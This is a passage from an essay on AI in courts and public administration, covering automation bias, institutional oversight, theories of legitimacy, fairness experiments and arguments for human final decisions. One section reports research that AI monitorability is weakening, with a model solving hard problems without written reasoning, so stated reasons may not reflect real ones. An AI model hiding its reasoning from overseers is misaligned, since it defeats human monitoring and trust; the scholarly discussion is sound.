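The rules also shift the blame. When Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although the department's leaders had chosen a system that the chief admitted was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. Green sees a similar contradiction in the Loomis ruling, because judges have no reason to consult a score that must not change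 a sentence.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead, which moves the main check to the time before an agency adopts a tool:

1. The agency explains in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and presents evidence that the planned human oversight works.
2. The public can review this justification, and the agency may not use the tool until it has democratic approval.

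Some uses would be prohibited whatever the evidence, because they violate fundamental rights. For other uses, Green's answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people decide, with AI help where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
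| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide, with AI help where rigorous research shows a benefit |

The argument is strongest against using a human reviewer to excuse a bad tool. A court that would trust a program only with a judge to correct it should know how many of the program's mistakes judges correct. Four numbers were enough to work this out in the earlier example, but few courts that buy such tools have them.

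Green's evidence is more mixed than his conclusion suggests. He cites a study of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. He calls some overrides detrimental on the basis of research that measures only how well judges predict, although sentencing also involves punishment and mercy. The court studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review show unhelpful overrides but do not show judges giving in to automation bias.

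His remedy also suits a ministry's purchase of a risk score, which is a single decision the public can debate, better than a law clerk's use of a chatbot in a browser, which involves no institutional decision. In courts, a government that approves or rejects the tools judges use could put pressure on the judges. A judicial council could hold the review in public and apply the same tests, which would protect judges better but give voters less say. Even then, a judge could sign an approved tool's drafts without reading them.

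### Remedies for passive approval

The best-supported proposal for making people think before they approve a recommendation is to have them form a view before they see it. Green cites experiments in which people who recorded a preliminary decision before seeing an algorithm's advice made better use of it. Most of this evidence comes from the laboratory, and no trial has yet tested the approach with judges who read AI-drafted judgments. A court could run such a trial fairly easily by hiding the draft in half of its cases until the judge has entered a provisional outcome and a one-sentence explanation.

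Another option is to leave out the recommendation. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested ways of helping people check factual claims. Showing them the AI's verdict helped when the verdict was right and hurt when it was wrong. Showing only the search results and evidence the AI had found also helped when the AI was right, but did no significant harm when it was wrong. A court tool built on this principle would list the documents relevant to a disputed point, including those that help the losing side, and leave the conclusion to the judge. But the participants were not judges, and a selective list of evidence can still steer someone who has no time to look further.

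There is poor evidence that explanations of AI recommendations help, although they are popular with lawmakers. Green reports studies in which explanations did not help people use predictions better, and others in which they increased trust in wrong advice. Misplaced trust is a particular problem with language models, which can write a fluent, plausible argument for almost any outcome.

The evidence that training helps is mixed. In experiments, automation bias has persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify a system's output. In Pakistan, however, tool-specific training led judges to use the chatbot more for improving and summarising text and less for open legal questions, where invented answers are most likely. So training can change which tasks people give to AI, and that may be easier than teaching them to spot its mistakes.

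Override records are common, but researchers have barely tested them. Some agencies require an official to justify each override in writing or get a supervisor's approval. Such a rule makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, as DOGE's spreadsheet did for staff who wanted to keep a regulation. Officials with many files left to review are likely to learn to agree.

Records can also make officials follow the AI less. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers whose use of AI was public followed its recommendations 4 to 8 percentage points less often, depending on the measure, and their accuracy fell slightly on one measure. Judges who expect others to count how often they agree with the AI may override it just to look independent. It would be fairer to require brief reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the judge agreed with the AI, and have another judge assess whether those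 reasons address the case file.

Minimum times per case have the least evidence behind them. A log would show a 40-second approval but not much else, and the right minimum depends on the case. The judges in the Pakistani experiment decided an average of 115 cases a month and spent about 16 hours a week on research and writing, or roughly 37 minutes per case. A fixed minimum of 30 minutes would waste time on an uncontested debt and could be far too short for a murder trial.

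Time limits would work better as a check on the court's workload than on the individual judge. A judge given 60 contested cases in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, including the hearing. The judge cannot read a 200-page file in that time, however the screen is designed, so the court that set the workload is as responsible for the unread drafts as the judge who signs them.

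## What legitimacy means and how it is measured

A court that gives its judges eight minutes per case may still issue judgments that are legally valid and that the public accepts. Whether those judgments are legitimate depends on which of three senses of the word we use.

Legal validity means that the right person or body made the decision in the way the law requires, and courts settle disputes about it. The moral right to bind people means that those subject to a decision ought to comply, even if nobody would punish them for refusing. Philosophers disagree about what creates this right. Acceptance means that the people affected regard the decision as rightful. Researchers can measure acceptance with surveys and experiments. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the moral sense prescriptive and acceptance descriptive, and holds that legitimacy is both.

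### Each sense without the others

A decision can be legally valid without being morally justified or accepted by the people it affects. Under the US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, a federal commissioner could send a Black person accused of escaping slavery to the person who claimed to own them. The accused could not testify, and the commissioner earned $10 for ordering the return but $5 for refusing it. The US Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1859. The orders still had no moral claim to obedience, and the people they affected fled or resisted.

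An order can also have a moral claim to obedience without legal force or acceptance. Suppose an engineer sees that a dam will fail within the hour and orders the village below to leave. She has no legal power over the villagers, and most of them think she is exaggerating. Many people would say the villagers ought to obey her anyway, although some philosophers would say they have a duty to leave but no duty to obey her.

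People can also accept rulings that have neither legal validity nor moral authority. Suppose a court registrar lets a chatbot decide 40 debt claims and puts a judge's name under the rulings. The debtors find the letters clear and polite, so they pay. The rulings are still invalid because no judge decided the claims, and the registrar has no moral claim to the obedience of people he deceived.

### Why anyone should obey

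Theories of legitimacy in the moral sense are about where a duty to obey comes from. Engel lists several, including those of the philosophers John Locke, John Rawls, H. L. A. Hart, Joseph Raz and Richard Brandt. Each implies a different requirement for a decision made with AI.

| Source of the duty to obey | What it asks of a decision made with AI |
|---|---|
| Actual consent (Locke) | People agreed to this way of deciding and knew what the system does |
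| Hypothetical consent (Rawls) | Reasonable people would agree to it on fair terms |
| Fair play (Hart) | People share the benefits and burdens of obeying, including the system's errors |
| Service (Raz) | Following the decisions helps people act on the reasons they already have |
| Good effects of general obedience (Brandt) | Everyone is better off if everyone complies, even after counting any loss of trust |
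| Democracy | The power to decide can be traced back to the voters |

Actual consent is too demanding a test for most public decisions, because hardly anyone has agreed to be subject to a tax office, whether or not it uses software. Fair play is a more useful test because it draws attention to who bears the errors. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 5% of benefit applicants overall, but 2% of native speakers and 20% of non-native speakers, who make up one in six applicants. Even if the overall rate seems tolerable, non-native speakers bear most of the errors, while the benefit of quick decisions goes mostly to everyone else.

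The democratic theory has had the most influence on law. As Engel explains, German constitutional law ideally requires two links between an official act and the people. The content of the act must trace back to a decision of parliament, and the official must hold office through a chain of appointments that starts with parliament. A program that applies a statute correctly can have the first link but not the second. German law sometimes allows private bodies to exercise public power, for instance because of their superior expertise, but the state must justify each exception.

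Nešpor, Jareš and Klimentová (2026), in *AI and Public Administration*, also base human-led public authority on democratic legitimacy and accountability, but they accept fully automated decisions under strict conditions, including a law that defines the scope of the automation and the decision criteria. On this view, elected representatives can authorise a method of making decisions as well as a person to make them.

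### Input, process and output

Political scientists often divide legitimacy by its source. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation and their power to choose who governs, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving problems well. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the institution's process between input and output is open, fair and accountable.

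Suppose a city uses a program to allocate flats. Input legitimacy depends on whether elected councillors chose the criteria and whether tenants had a say in them. Process legitimacy depends on whether applicants can find out how the program assessed them and challenge a mistake. Output legitimacy depends on whether the flats go quickly to the people who need them. The program could improve output legitimacy by cutting the waiting time from months to days, but still have weak process legitimacy if rejected applicants can't find out why they were turned down.

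Output legitimacy became important in debates about the European Union. When critics complained that voters had too little influence, defenders could point to achievements such as the common market. Supporters of government by AI could make the same argument. The United Arab Emirates, for example, plans to write laws with AI and promises that they will work better, although no elected chamber has to approve them.

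Process can fail even when an elected parliament has approved a system. The Dutch parliament authorised SyRI, which combined government databases to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that SyRI violated the right to private life. Nešpor and colleagues attribute the ruling to SyRI's lack of transparency, human oversight and proper safeguards.

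Language models add a problem for input legitimacy because their outputs reflect values that no voter chose. Engel tested four leading models on dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. All four were more willing than human participants to divert a runaway trolley. Three also usually chose to push someone off a bridge or give up a patient who would otherwise survive, while Claude was very hesitant to do either. If a health ministry uses one of these models to draft rules on scarce treatment, its choice of supplier may therefore change the policy without any politician having decided on the change.

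It is unclear how far good results can make up for weak participation. In another experiment that Engel describes, participants earned money with a tedious task and paid 30% of it in tax, which went to charitable organisations. By default, chance determined who received the money. Participants could pay for a system that gave them influence over the choice, and when it gave them more influence, they paid more for it and evaded less tax. But most also believed, correctly, that other people would choose recipients they liked. Engel and his co-authors concluded that participants wanted a say mainly to get the result they preferred.

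If that holds for government, people might give up some influence to an AI system that reliably delivered what they wanted. But students choosing between charities risk very little, whereas citizens who give up influence over taxes or policing also lose the means to correct the system when it stops delivering what they want.

### The case for obeying an accurate machine

Raz gives output legitimacy the most philosophical support. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he gives the example of two people who take a dispute over money to an arbitrator. They already have reasons that bear on who should pay, such as their contract and the work one of them has done. A good arbitrator bases the award on those reasons. The parties then follow the award instead of weighing the reasons again, because doing so would make the arbitration pointless.

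Raz develops this into a general test, the normal justification thesis. An authority is normally justified if people are likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by accepting its directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons on their own.

Raz's test does not require the authority to be human. Suppose airlines and passengers who work out compensation themselves reach the correct sum in 60 of 100 disputes, while a judge does so in 90 and a program in 98. Both the judge and the program pass the test, and the program passes by a wider margin, because an airline that follows it will pay what it owes more often than one that follows the judge.

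The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that knowing better does not give anyone the right to command. An investor who would always do better by following a financial expert has a good reason to listen, but does not wrong the expert by ignoring the advice. The engineer at the dam is in a similar position. A court claims more, because it tells the losing party that they have a duty to comply.

In later work, Raz added the condition that authority is justified only where acting correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. He also thought that political authority normally depends on actual power, because much of its value lies in coordinating people, which an authority that nobody follows cannot do. A program therefore does not displace a judge merely by being more accurate. But on Raz's view, a legislature that could give the job to either would have a reason to choose the more accurate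 program.

That reason is convincing for bound decisions such as flight compensation but much weaker for discretionary ones such as prison sentences, which have no agreed correct answers.

### Rule by algorithm

The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from "she knows better" to "she should rule" the expert/boss fallacy. He was arguing against epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. He holds that political power must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people can disagree about who the experts are.

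In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher applies this argument to software:

1. The quality of the results matters to the legitimacy of public decisions.
2. Algorithms increasingly find better results than people do, so governments have a reason to rely on them.
3. As governments do so, fewer people can take part in the decisions or understand how they came about.
4. Legitimacy also requires participation and understanding, so it can suffer even while the results improve.

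Danaher considers two responses. People could resist by keeping algorithms out of some decisions, which would mean giving up the algorithms' benefits there. Or they could adapt, for example by making the systems more transparent or improving people's ability to follow them. He doubts that either response would succeed without sacrificing other things people value.

The best reply is that most people never took part in official decisions or understood them. A claimant who got a two-line refusal from an unknown clerk in 1990 knew no more about the decision than someone refused by an algorithm today. A published formula could even be easier to understand than a clerk's habits.

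The reply is convincing for individual decisions that people can challenge, but less so for decisions about which laws to pass or repeal, where participation has always been part of the purpose. *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* also limits its claim to certain forms of decision-making, concluding that legitimacy would suffer if people handed these to AI systems.

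### Reasons that the public can examine

In *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Legitimacy* (2022), Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari start from a theory under which the decisions of courts and agencies are democratically legitimate only if they serve the elected lawmaker's aims and rest on publicly accessible reasons that fit those aims. They argue that decisions determined by machine learning fail this test because they result from opaque statistical operations.

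Suppose a program refuses someone housing benefit because they own a prepaid phone, and past applicants with prepaid phones were often overpaid. Parliament created the benefit for people with low incomes, and owning a prepaid phone is no reason to deny it to them, even if the prediction is accurate. An applicant who never learns that the program used this information cannot object to its use.

Beckman and his co-authors do not reject every use of such systems. In their view, the harm depends on how far the system replaces decisions that people used to base on accessible reasons, and on whether the institution around it still makes sure that someone gives reasons.

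One can object that human officials do not meet this standard either, since they may refuse an application out of dislike and then write down a respectable reason. If legitimacy requires only that adequate reasons be available, it resembles the reasons test that some courts apply, and a language model can supply such reasons for almost any decision. If the stated reasons must be the ones that produced the decision, the requirement resembles the process test, and compliance is hard to check for both machines and judges. The second version fits the argument better, because a benefit refusal that depends on a phone does not become democratic when a well-written letter attributes it to income.

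In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar argues that people who hold power must use it for a good purpose, follow a proper procedure, and have the authority to use it at all. Members of the community must be able to establish that these conditions are met, so the powerful have to explain their decisions and the computer systems behind them. They owe this explanation to the whole political community as well as to the person affected.

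An applicant may receive a clear letter stating that her income is €30 above the limit, but she still cannot see that the program overestimates the income of people with several part-time jobs, because that pattern appears only across thousands of cases. A journalist or a member of parliament could find it if the agency had to explain the system publicly. In court, the parties also need an explanation addressed to them. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and Van Domselaar, 2025) bases rights to an explanation on the value of being able to contest a decision.

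The most practical objection to Lazar is that explanations help people cheat. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) imagine a reckless driver who learns that a robot judge fines the owners of flashy cars more heavily, and paints her red car black. They point out that this works only because the system relies on a proxy for the conduct the law regulates. If fines depended only on speed, the driver could avoid one only by slowing down. Fraud detection depends on such proxies, so an agency may have good reason to keep some details secret. It has far less reason to do so when a system decides what someone is owed.

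### How people rate a robot judge

Experiments can test acceptance more directly. In September 2020, Chen and colleagues asked 1,710 American adults to read about an invented man called John Smith. In different versions he unsuccessfully sought a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail after the police found marijuana in his car, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter.

The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether people could follow and replicate the reasoning. At a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words so the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions.

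Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and on average rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. A hearing raised ratings by 0.30 points and understandable reasoning by 0.31. The gap was not significantly larger for manslaughter sentencing than for the refund for a damaged camera lens, although only sentencing calls for moral judgement. A second experiment, which used only the bail case and had 5,086 participants, found a gap of 0.58 points. In that experiment, a hearing raised ratings by 0.29 points and understandable reasoning by 0.30.

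A hearing made the human judge and the algorithm seem fairer by similar amounts, so a human judge who holds a hearing is still seen as fairer than an algorithm that offers one. The algorithm was seen as equally fair only when it offered both a hearing and understandable reasoning while the human offered neither. That comparison is still relevant where courts decide many cases on paper and have no time for hearings.

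The researchers estimated that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap in the bail case, beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, and the sense that John could make his own arguments for only 2%. These estimates rest on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. If they are roughly right, public evidence that AI decides accurately would narrow the gap. The answers date from 2020 and 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, so the gap may have changed since.

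### Whether a human final decision restores fairness

In courts, giving a human the final say seems to remove most or all of the human–AI fairness gap. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants on sentencing, bail and arbitration. The experiments included a human who consults an algorithm's recommendation but keeps final authority. According to a seminar summary by the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025), the researchers also varied whether the human review was thorough or brief.

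Even when the human gave the case minimal scrutiny, the gap disappeared among White and conservative participants, but it only narrowed among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate.

People sometimes do care how much of the work humans do. In an earlier experiment on public decisions by two members of the same team, participants rated a machine combined with close human involvement as the fairest. They rated a machine with little human involvement about as fair as a human working alone, and a machine alone as the least fair.

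*AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) also found that people rated an AI judge as less fair than a human judge, but rated a human and an AI together as about as fair as a human alone. With only 264 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference between the human-AI pair and the human alone.

Results for political decisions differ slightly. In April 2019, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich showed each of 572 people, recruited through a German research panel, one of three ways to set the EU budget. Either politicians decided alone, an AI system decided alone, or politicians passed a budget that the AI had suggested. Participants rated input, process and output on five-point scales.

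| Compared with politicians alone | AI decides alone | AI suggests, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Input: citizens can take part and have influence | 0.49 lower | 0.26 lower |
| Process: fair, satisfactory and appropriate | 0.35 lower | No significant difference |
| Output: reaches its goals | 0.22 lower | No significant difference |
| Output: participants agree with the decision | 0.35 lower | No significant difference |

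Having politicians make the final decision restored the ratings for process and output but reversed only about half of the loss in input. Participants may have felt that a machine's proposal left citizens with even less influence. They already thought citizens had little, since they rated decisions by politicians alone at only 1.9 out of 5 on input.

Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis*, found a similar pattern among 1,205 Germans in the summer of 2022. Some read that an AI system proposed sites for wind turbines, and others that a citizens' council did. In both versions, a regional authority had to approve the sites. The AI version scored 0.23 points lower on input, again on a five-point scale, but did not differ significantly on process or output. Describing energy supply as a matter of national security made no difference.

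The lower score for input may have little to do with AI. A citizens' council visibly gives people a say, whereas the AI system only used data about local acceptance. Planning authorities do not routinely hold such councils, so Lünich and colleagues expect that the gap might be smaller if the AI system were compared with ordinary planning.

### Whether reasons narrow the gap

Giving people reasons specific to their own case can considerably narrow the fairness gap between human and automated decisions. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 Germans three official decisions, on an asylum seeker's request to move closer to his sister, a mother's request for a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a student's application to a master's programme. Each letter either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully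 automated.

The researchers also varied the reasons. The mother's letter, for example, could contain:

- no reason;
- a statement that the office had followed the applicable regulations;
- the general criteria for allocating places;
- the criteria and the cause of the refusal, namely that the centres she had chosen were full;
- the criteria and what would have changed the result, namely considering centres further away.

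When the letter gave no reasons or only general ones, participants rated the automated decisions at least 0.47 points lower than the human ones on a seven-point scale. The gap shrank to 0.17 points when the letter gave the cause and to 0.21 when it explained what would have changed the result. For the asylum seeker and the student, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Specific reasons improved German participants' ratings of both human and automated decisions, but they helped automated decisions more. In the American experiments, understandable reasoning helped both about equally, possibly because participants learned only that a man named John could follow the reasoning, while the Germans read the actual reason. An agency that wants people to accept automated decisions should probably tell each person what decided their case before it publishes technical details about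 the system.

### Why acceptance cannot settle the moral question

Some of these results show that perceived fairness can easily rise without the decision improving. In the German experiment, participants gave higher ratings when the letter said that the office had followed the applicable regulations, which they could have assumed anyway. In the American court experiments, a brief human review reassured many people as much as a thorough one, even though a brief review can miss something important to the defendant's case.

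Chen and colleagues acknowledge that deception can win people's acceptance. A government could hold long hearings that never change the outcome, or have a machine issue soothing but untrue explanations. If people accepted the results, their acceptance would be evidence that the deception had worked. Under consent-based theories, acceptance has moral weight only if people know what they are accepting and have a real chance to refuse.

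A survey can establish that people believe a court has the right to bind them, but that belief could be mistaken even if they were given honest information. The law professor Lyria Bennett Moses argues in UNSW's *AI Insider* (2026) that even if AI produced perfect-looking rulings and everyone approved, the process would still be flawed, because an AI system cannot be subject to the law as a judge is. One can accept that public approval does not prove legitimacy without sharing her view of AI.

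The same applies when people reject a decision. If a program calculated benefits correctly and explained them well, public dislike would not prove that it wronged anyone. The dislike could still cause practical problems, because research in legal psychology suggests that people are more willing to obey the law when they think its procedures are fair.

Nearly all participants in these experiments were also judging someone else's case. A person who has lost a home or a child might see a brief review very differently. An average can hide such disagreement, especially when the people with the most reason to distrust the courts are a minority of the sample. Low acceptance in one group is a good reason to check whether the system makes more mistakes in that group's cases, even if the overall rating is high.

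## The arguments for and against a human final decision

Public approval cannot prove that people are morally obliged to obey a decision, so anyone who wants a person to keep the final decision needs other arguments. None of the five main arguments should depend on AI being bad at law, because such an argument would weaken as models improve. *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* (Ehrlich, 2026) points out that generative AI can already read the briefs in an appeal, analyse the legal issues and draft a competent opinion.

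### Authorisation

Hardly anyone disputes that a court issues judgments in the name of the state, or that a judgment can take away someone's home or liberty. One argument for a human final decision adds that only people appointed under the law can act for the state, and that no AI system holds a judge's office. An AI ruling is therefore not a judgment until a judge decides to make it one, even if the judge could not have written anything as good. The premise about appointment is true of courts but less so of public administration, where some Australian statutes treat a program's output as an office-holder's decision.

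The obvious objection is that a legislature can change the law. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor who defends AI judges, accepts in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) that the United States would have to amend its constitution first. He reads the article on the federal courts as referring to human judges, who take an oath and receive a salary. He also thinks that such a dramatic change should have the support of a supermajority, after long experience with AI assistants and arbitrators. Such support is conceivable. Volokh cites polls in which Americans' approval of in vitro fertilisation rose from 26% in 1969 to 60% in 1978.

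The argument settles what judges may do today but not what a legislature should allow later. It still matters to that later choice, because it implies that those with the power to change the rule must do so openly. If judges gradually stop reading the drafts they sign, a country can end up with AI judges without anyone having voted to allow them.

### Answerability

The argument from answerability has three premises, and each is only partly true.

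1. People who hold power over others must be open to questioning and removal. Judges meet this standard only in part, since they deliberate in secret and US federal judges keep their posts for life unless Congress removes them. They answer mainly by giving reasons that a higher court can review.
2. An AI system cannot answer for its decisions. As Lyria Bennett Moses observes in the UNSW article, it is meaningless to send one to jail. But its operator can correct it or switch it off, and a correction improves every later decision, whereas a reprimand affects one judge.
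3. A person who makes the final decision can answer for it. This is true only if the person had real control over the decision.

The third premise often fails in practice. If a judge has one minute to review each draft and signs a wrong eviction order, the signature mainly shifts blame away from the officials who bought the system and set the workload, as Green warns. That may be worse than naming nobody as responsible, because it makes the problem look solved.

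An institution could be made to answer instead. A justice minister could publish the system's error rate, compensate people for wrong decisions and resign if there were too many. That may be enough for a miscalculated court fee. But the minister can answer only for the system as a whole, and an error rate doesn't explain to a woman why she must spend 26 months in prison when the law allowed 18. The system could give her reasons, but it could not take responsibility for them. Answerability therefore supports a human decision where someone must account for a choice in a particular case, and only if that person had the time and information to choose differently.

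### Reasons

Parties can contest a decision properly only if the stated reasons are the real ones. Suppose a family court stops a father from seeing his daughter and gives three missed visits as its reason. He appeals and proves that he was in hospital each time. If the missed visits were the real reason, the appeal court should overturn the order. If the family court had another reason and did not state it, he has refuted one that made no difference to the outcome.

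The second premise is that an AI system's stated reasons may not be the real ones, and recent evidence supports it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before release. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening. In the technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

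One property is that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. Models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take about six minutes.

If a model can reach a difficult answer without writing anything down, a court cannot assume that the text of a ruling records how the model reached it. This result comes from mathematics problems, so it does not show that a model's legal reasons are false.

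Volokh denies the last premise, that human reasons are different. He argues that people often cannot tell why they reached a judgment, especially about whether to believe a witness. They react first and then offer an explanation they hope will persuade. In his view, an AI judge only has to do the same.

It may even be easier to test whether evidence affected an AI's decision than a judge's. A court could run the father's case a thousand times with the hospital records and a thousand times without them, and see whether the result changed. Nobody can do that with a judge, who would remember the case. But writing the reasons gives a judge a chance to reconsider. A system that produces the outcome first and then a justification lacks that check, although a court could require a system that reasons before it decides.

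The argument from reasons therefore does not show that a human must decide, but it does show that when a judge adopts an AI draft without thinking it through, the reasons in the judgment may be neither the grounds on which the system chose the outcome nor the judge's own.

### Shared exposure

Another argument is meant to hold even if machines become better than judges by every practical measure. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, start from the democratic idea that people who judge one another should be able to change places. A judge should therefore be liable to the kind of judgment he or she imposes. An AI system cannot stand trial, so they conclude that it should not judge until AI systems can also be defendants.

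The democratic ideal of shared exposure is attractive, but many human judges fall short of it. An immigration judge who is a citizen cannot be deported, and a judge with a secure salary is unlikely to be evicted over two months' unpaid rent. The ideal fits juries better, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson use the criminal jury as their main example. If shared exposure were strictly necessary, it would rule out immigration judges as well as AI. It makes more sense as something courts can have to varying degrees.

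Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that the ideal is necessary for human judges but doubts that it applies to AI. The ideal serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. For example, judges who live under the same law as everyone else have a reason not to make it cruel. If tests could show that a program was not cruel, it might not matter that the program does not live under the law.

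*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) argues that people who can imagine themselves in the dock find it easier to be merciful. It also argues that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. Volokh would reply that defendants need merciful judgments rather than merciful judges. He would prefer a program if experienced evaluators, not knowing which sentences came from it, found its sentences the most compassionate.

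Which side is right depends on what mercy is. A program can show mercy if mercy is just a lighter sentence than the offence deserves, but not if mercy requires someone entitled to punish to choose not to punish in full. Similarly, a bank's computer does not forgive a loan when a fault sets the balance to zero. The defendant goes home on the same day either way, and people will disagree about how much it matters whether anyone in the community decided to be lenient.

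### Independence

Whoever trains, configures or updates an AI system can affect what it recommends, deliberately or not. If many courts use the same system, that person or company can steer all their judges at once, even though judges are supposed to be independent.

Suppose 400 judges pass 50,000 prison sentences a year. Some judges are harsh and others lenient, so no single person controls the average. The judges then all begin to follow the same AI system, and an update makes its recommended sentences two months longer. That adds 100,000 months, or more than 8,300 years, of prison time a year. Every sentence may still be within the lawful range, so no individual appeal would reveal the change. Bennett Moses has the same worry about biased data and the goals of the companies that make the systems, which could skew decisions as a whole even if each one is plausible.

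The main objection is that parliaments and supreme courts also steer many judges at once, and that this is desirable because defendants should not get different sentences just because they were assigned different judges. But parliaments do this through published laws, which lawyers can read and challenge, whereas an update to a model may change sentencing without anyone announcing a new policy.

A state could partly answer the argument by building its own system, publishing how it works and testing every update on old cases. That would limit a company's influence but could increase the government's, because a ministry that configured the system could sway cases in which the state is a party. An independent judicial council would be a safer owner. Outsiders could also attack the system, and Volokh himself considers hacking and the exploitation of unexpected faults the most serious practical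 concern about AI judges.

Giving judges the final decision protects independence only if they exercise their own judgment. If all 400 judges accept the longer sentences the system recommends, the defendants are no better off than if it had decided alone. Courts that want this protection need judges to work out a sentence before seeing the recommendation, and may also need several systems from different suppliers. The drawback is that judges without a common system may disagree as often as the Texas magistrates whom Manchanda and colleagues studied.

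### Volokh's test of persuasion

Volokh thinks courts should compare AI judges with human judges by their opinions and ignore how they produce them. He calls his method the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. John Henry won, but the railway could not hire a team of John Henrys, so the drill only had to beat the average worker. For judges, the test would work as follows:

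1. The program and, say, ten average judges write opinions on the same ten cases.
2. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote them.
3. The members of the panel state which opinions persuade them that the result is right.
4. The program passes if it persuades them at least as often as the average judge does.

Volokh uses persuasion as the standard because experts often disagree about which result is correct. The program could write the most persuasive opinion it can for each possible result, then choose the result whose opinion it rates most persuasive. A program that passed the test could start by drafting opinions for judges. If judges almost never had to change its drafts, the state could promote it to judge, much as a law firm makes an associate a partner and stops reviewing every brief.

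An eloquent opinion can leave out an important document, so Volokh would test the program's fact-finding separately, on cases where the organisers know what happened. He also proposes checking for prejudice by giving the program the same case twice and changing only a witness's sex or race.

However, persuasion is a poor standard in close cases. Suppose the best opinion for the tenant scores 80 and the best one for the landlord scores 83, only because the landlord's side makes a neater story. The program chooses the landlord, the panel agrees, and the result is right by Volokh's standard. He trusts retired judges to resist manipulation because they have decades of experience with skilled advocates, but no human advocate could write thousands of versions of an argument and submit the one most likely to convince a judge.

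Ten cases would also reveal little about rare but serious failures. A program that makes a disastrous mistake in one case in 500 has a 98% chance of making none in a ten-case test, and a 37% chance of making none even in a 500-case test. Such a program may repeat the mistake in every courtroom that uses it, whereas a human judge with a similar flaw affects one courtroom.

Evaluators also judge an opinion by the law of their own time. In the Mabo case of 1992, Australia's highest court rejected the legal basis on which colonial law had ignored Indigenous ownership of land. Bennett Moses cites the case as an example of judges rethinking the law instead of following precedent. An AI system might propose a similar change, but a panel that valued consistency with precedent could mark it down. Volokh recognises the worry that an opinion may persuade people today and prove unsound later.

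He disagrees most deeply with defenders of human judges about what judges are for. He regards the oath, a judge's sense of responsibility and public scrutiny of a judge's integrity as means to fair and sound results, and he sees no reason to insist on them if a program achieves better results without them. The arguments from answerability and shared exposure rest on the view that some of these are valuable in themselves. A writing competition cannot decide which view is right.

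### Huq's right to a well-calibrated decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers four possible justifications for such a right: accuracy, the interest of those affected in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for reasoned and individual treatment, and wider effects on society. He finds that none of them supports a general right.

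Insisting on human decisions can do harm. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city stopped using it under pressure from residents and returned to human decisions, and it then found far fewer of these pipes.

In discussing individual treatment, Huq considers the objection that a court is guessing when it orders someone to pay because 90% of similar claims are valid. The objection rests on an analogy with a laptop whose screen is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, guesses that the screen is blue, while a friend looks at it and sees that it is. Both may be right, but only the friend's belief depends on the screen's actual colour. Huq replies that such guessing mainly weakens deterrence, which is the state's concern and not the individual's. He adds that humans sometimes lack individual evidence and machines sometimes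 have it.

The first part of this reply overlooks that a man who has already paid his debt has a complaint of his own if the court would have ordered him to pay no matter what he had done. But the second part answers that complaint. The man needs a decision based on his own evidence, which does not have to come from a human. A program that takes his receipt into account treats him as an individual, which a judge who ignores it fails to do.

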